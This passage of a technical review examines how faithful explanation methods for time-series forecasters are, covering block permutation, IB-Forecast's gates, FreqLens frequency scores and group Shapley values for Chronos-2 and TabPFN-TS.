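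Removing a few top-ranked lags barely reduced accuracy, but removing the whole block of lags for a true driver reduced it a lot. Pizarroso Gonzalo takes this to confirm that the lags are redundant. If the models were retrained after each removal, the small losses show that other lags contain the same information. Without retraining, they suggest that the original model spread its reliance over many lags. Removing a block also takes away more inputs than removing a few lags, which accounts for part of the contrast.

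The study also compared ordinary permutation with blocked permutation, which moves whole stretches of a series and keeps the order within each stretch. Blocked permutation gave more cautious and reliable estimates of how much a model relies on an input, and it sometimes changed the ranking of the drivers in seasonal data.

Shuffling in blocks could change how inputs rank. Suppose an input has a variance of 1, a daily pattern accounts for 80% of that variance, and the days are otherwise unrelated. With ordinary shuffling, the mean squared difference between each reading and its replacement is 2. If the blocks are whole days, each replacement comes from the same hour of the day, so the mean squared difference is only 0.4. In a linear model, the input's score is then a fifth of its score under ordinary shuffling, while the score of an input without a daily pattern stays the same.

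Block shuffling can still create jumps within a window. If an analyst moves only lag 1, its new value usually comes from a different stretch of the series than lag 2. In a series without a daily pattern, such as an AR(1) process, the difference between the two lags varies about as much as it does with ordinary shuffling. A daily pattern makes the jump smaller, because the new value comes from the same hour of the day, but doesn't remove it. Moving all the lags of a variable together avoids these jumps.

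### IB-Forecast: explaining only the departures

A daily pattern can dominate an importance plot even when an engineer already knows about it. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a forecaster, IB-Forecast, that removes the pattern before it selects any inputs:

1. Subtract the window's mean μ from each series and divide by its standard deviation σ.
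2. Subtract a learned seasonal profile Q, which holds one typical value for each point in the cycle.
3. Cut the remaining departures into pieces, usually 12 steps long, and let a small transformer open or close a gate for each piece.
4. Forecast the future departures from the open pieces alone, then add back the profile, spread and level.

The open gates are the explanation, so the method needs no separate attribution step.

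Closing a piece's gate sets its departure to zero, which corresponds to a reading of μ + σQ. Suppose demand in a window has a mean μ of 30 gigawatts and a standard deviation σ of 4, and the profile Q at 6 p.m. is 1.2, so the expected reading is 34.8 gigawatts. If the real reading is 36, closing the gate in effect replaces it with 34.8, whereas occlusion would replace it with 0 or 30. The explanation therefore covers the 1.2 gigawatts above the expected reading rather than the evening peak.

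Removing the profile takes away the daily correlation but leaves the short-term correlation. For example, a cold morning raises demand for several hours in a row, so the departures in those hours are still similar. For an AR(1) series, which has no cycle, the profile would be close to zero and the second step would change almost nothing.

A closed gate also doesn't mean that the lags behind it are unused. Zheng and colleagues guarantee that closed pieces have no effect on the forecast once the level, the spread, the profile and the choice of gates are fixed. But the level and spread are computed from the whole window, including the closed pieces. For example, raising all 12 readings in a closed piece by 8 units raises the mean of a 96-step window by 1 unit. The transformer also processes every piece before it selects which gates to open.

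The second route probably shows up in their own tests. If the gates stayed the same, keeping only the selected pieces would reproduce the forecast exactly. On ETTh1, a data set from electricity transformers, keeping only those pieces changed the forecast 7% as much as removing everything did.

Those tests subtract this change from the change caused by deleting the selected pieces. IB-Forecast scored 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85 on three data sets, compared with 0.82, 0.64 and 0.70 for occlusion applied to the same model. The tests replaced deleted values with IB-Forecast's own seasonal profile, so they define a missing input as the model does. They also give higher scores to concentrated explanations. DLinear, a linear forecaster, has exact attributions because its weights are known, yet it scored between 0.39 and 0.84.

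### Recovering planted events

Zheng and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with a planted ground truth. Each window has four series of 96 steps, with a level, a spread, a 24-step cycle and irrelevant background waves. On average, half of the series also contain an event that affects the future. The event is a six-step pulse, a 24-step ramp ("trend") or a pulse accompanied by a weaker, noisier copy of itself ("decoy"). The copy helps predict the future but isn't part of the ground truth.

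This table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance:

| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |

PatchDecomp is a separate forecaster that adds up contributions from pieces of the window. The last three methods explain IB-Forecast.

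The gates rank first in every column, but they are imprecise and tend to include extra steps around each event. Their area under the precision curve for pulses was 0.47, compared with 0.71 for occlusion and 0.76 for PatchDecomp. Using so little of the window also made IB-Forecast's forecasts worse. Its squared error on the pulse data was 0.30, compared with 0.16 for PatchDecomp, which uses the whole window.

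The data suit IB-Forecast because they consist of the same level, spread and cycle that the model removes. Each planted event also averages zero over the window, so the level contains no information about it and the test can't detect the leak through the level. Removing the seasonal profile from the model lowered the area under the ROC curve for pulses from 0.876 to 0.631, because the model used up its open gates on the cycle. It also raised the forecast error on ETTh1 by about 10%. Both results show how much the short explanation depends on a pattern that the gates don't explain.

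The decoy result depends on β, the weight of a penalty that pulls each gate towards a preset probability of being open. With β = 0.1, the area was between 0.85 and 0.88. With β = 0.02, it was between 0.09 and 0.36, so the gates tended to rank the copy above the real pulse. β was also 0.02 for seven of the eight real data sets, with a different preset probability, so the synthetic result does not guarantee that the real models ignore weaker copies.

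An explanation that selects the copy may be faithful. If the gates open on the copy, the forecaster uses it, even though selecting it is an error under the answer key. PatchDecomp's lower decoy score has the same ambiguity, because Zheng and colleagues attribute it to that model's use of the copy.

A sparse model also must select among lags that contain nearly the same information. IB-Forecast's forecast error varied little between training runs on real data, but the paper doesn't compare the gates between runs. Anyone who relies on the gates should retrain the model a few times and check whether the same pieces stay open.

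### Scoring cycles instead of lags

*FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores frequencies, so that an explanation might refer to "the daily cycle" instead of lag 24. The model learns 32 cosine waves and selects eight for each forecast. A small network turns each selected wave into a contribution, and the model sums the contributions. In such a sum, each term is its own Shapley value, so the scores are exact.

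They are exact only for that part of the model. A second network reads the whole window directly, and the forecast is a weighted average of the two parts. On road-traffic data, a version without the second network had a squared error of 3.14, compared with 0.27 for the full model. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1 on data scaled this way.

Chen and colleagues also removed frequencies to test the scores. Removing eight changed the traffic forecasts by about 0.0000015 on the same scale. Either the frequency part contributes almost nothing or the test went wrong. They acknowledge that the changes are smaller than the theory predicts and rely instead on the proof, which doesn't cover the second network.

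The claim that the model discovers real cycles is weaker than it looks. All five training runs on the traffic data found periods near 24 and 12 hours. But the 32 waves start with periods spaced evenly on a log scale between 2 and 96 hours, so one begins at about 24.3 hours and another at about 11.5. Both would count as matches before any training, because the researchers allow an error of 15%. On weather data, every run found a "weekly" cycle of exactly 160.0 hours. The model limits periods to ten times the 16-hour window, or 160 hours, so these waves had reached the limit.

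### Withholding blocks of past load from Chronos-2

*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* computes importance scores for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS as group Shapley values. It divides past electricity demand into four blocks and treats temperature, sunlight and holidays as three more groups. These seven groups have 128 combinations, few enough to run them all. This takes about 5 seconds per explanation for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS.

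Both models accept incomplete histories, so the method withholds a block instead of filling it in. Chronos-2 receives a marker for missing values, while TabPFN-TS receives a table without those rows. This avoids the jumps that zeros or shuffled values create. However, the model forecasts as well as it can from the remaining data, much as a retrained model would. For an ideal forecaster, the result would be the conditional value function, which shares credit between blocks that contain the same information.

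The scores for past load are consistent with that kind of sharing:

| Past load | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Rest of the last week | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Two to four weeks back | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Older | 23.6% | 29.2% |

If any one of the four blocks were enough to produce the same forecast, whichever was added first would get all the credit, and each block's average over the possible orders would be a quarter of past load's total. For Chronos-2, each block's share would be 22.3%, which is close to the actual shares. The nearly equal scores are therefore weak evidence that Chronos-2 draws equally on all four blocks when it has the full history.

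The study's main text checks the scores only against domain knowledge and doesn't test their faithfulness. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, by an overlapping group of researchers, compares a related method with known explanations on synthetic data. That test used a transformer designed to forecast from subsets of its inputs, so it doesn't validate the scores for Chronos-2.

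The 128 forecasts behind each explanation would allow a partial check without running the model again. An analyst could compare the forecast from all inputs with the one that lacks only the last day, and the forecast from no inputs with the one based on the last day alone. If the first two forecasts are nearly identical and the second two are far apart, most of the last day's score comes from information that the model can also get from its other inputs.
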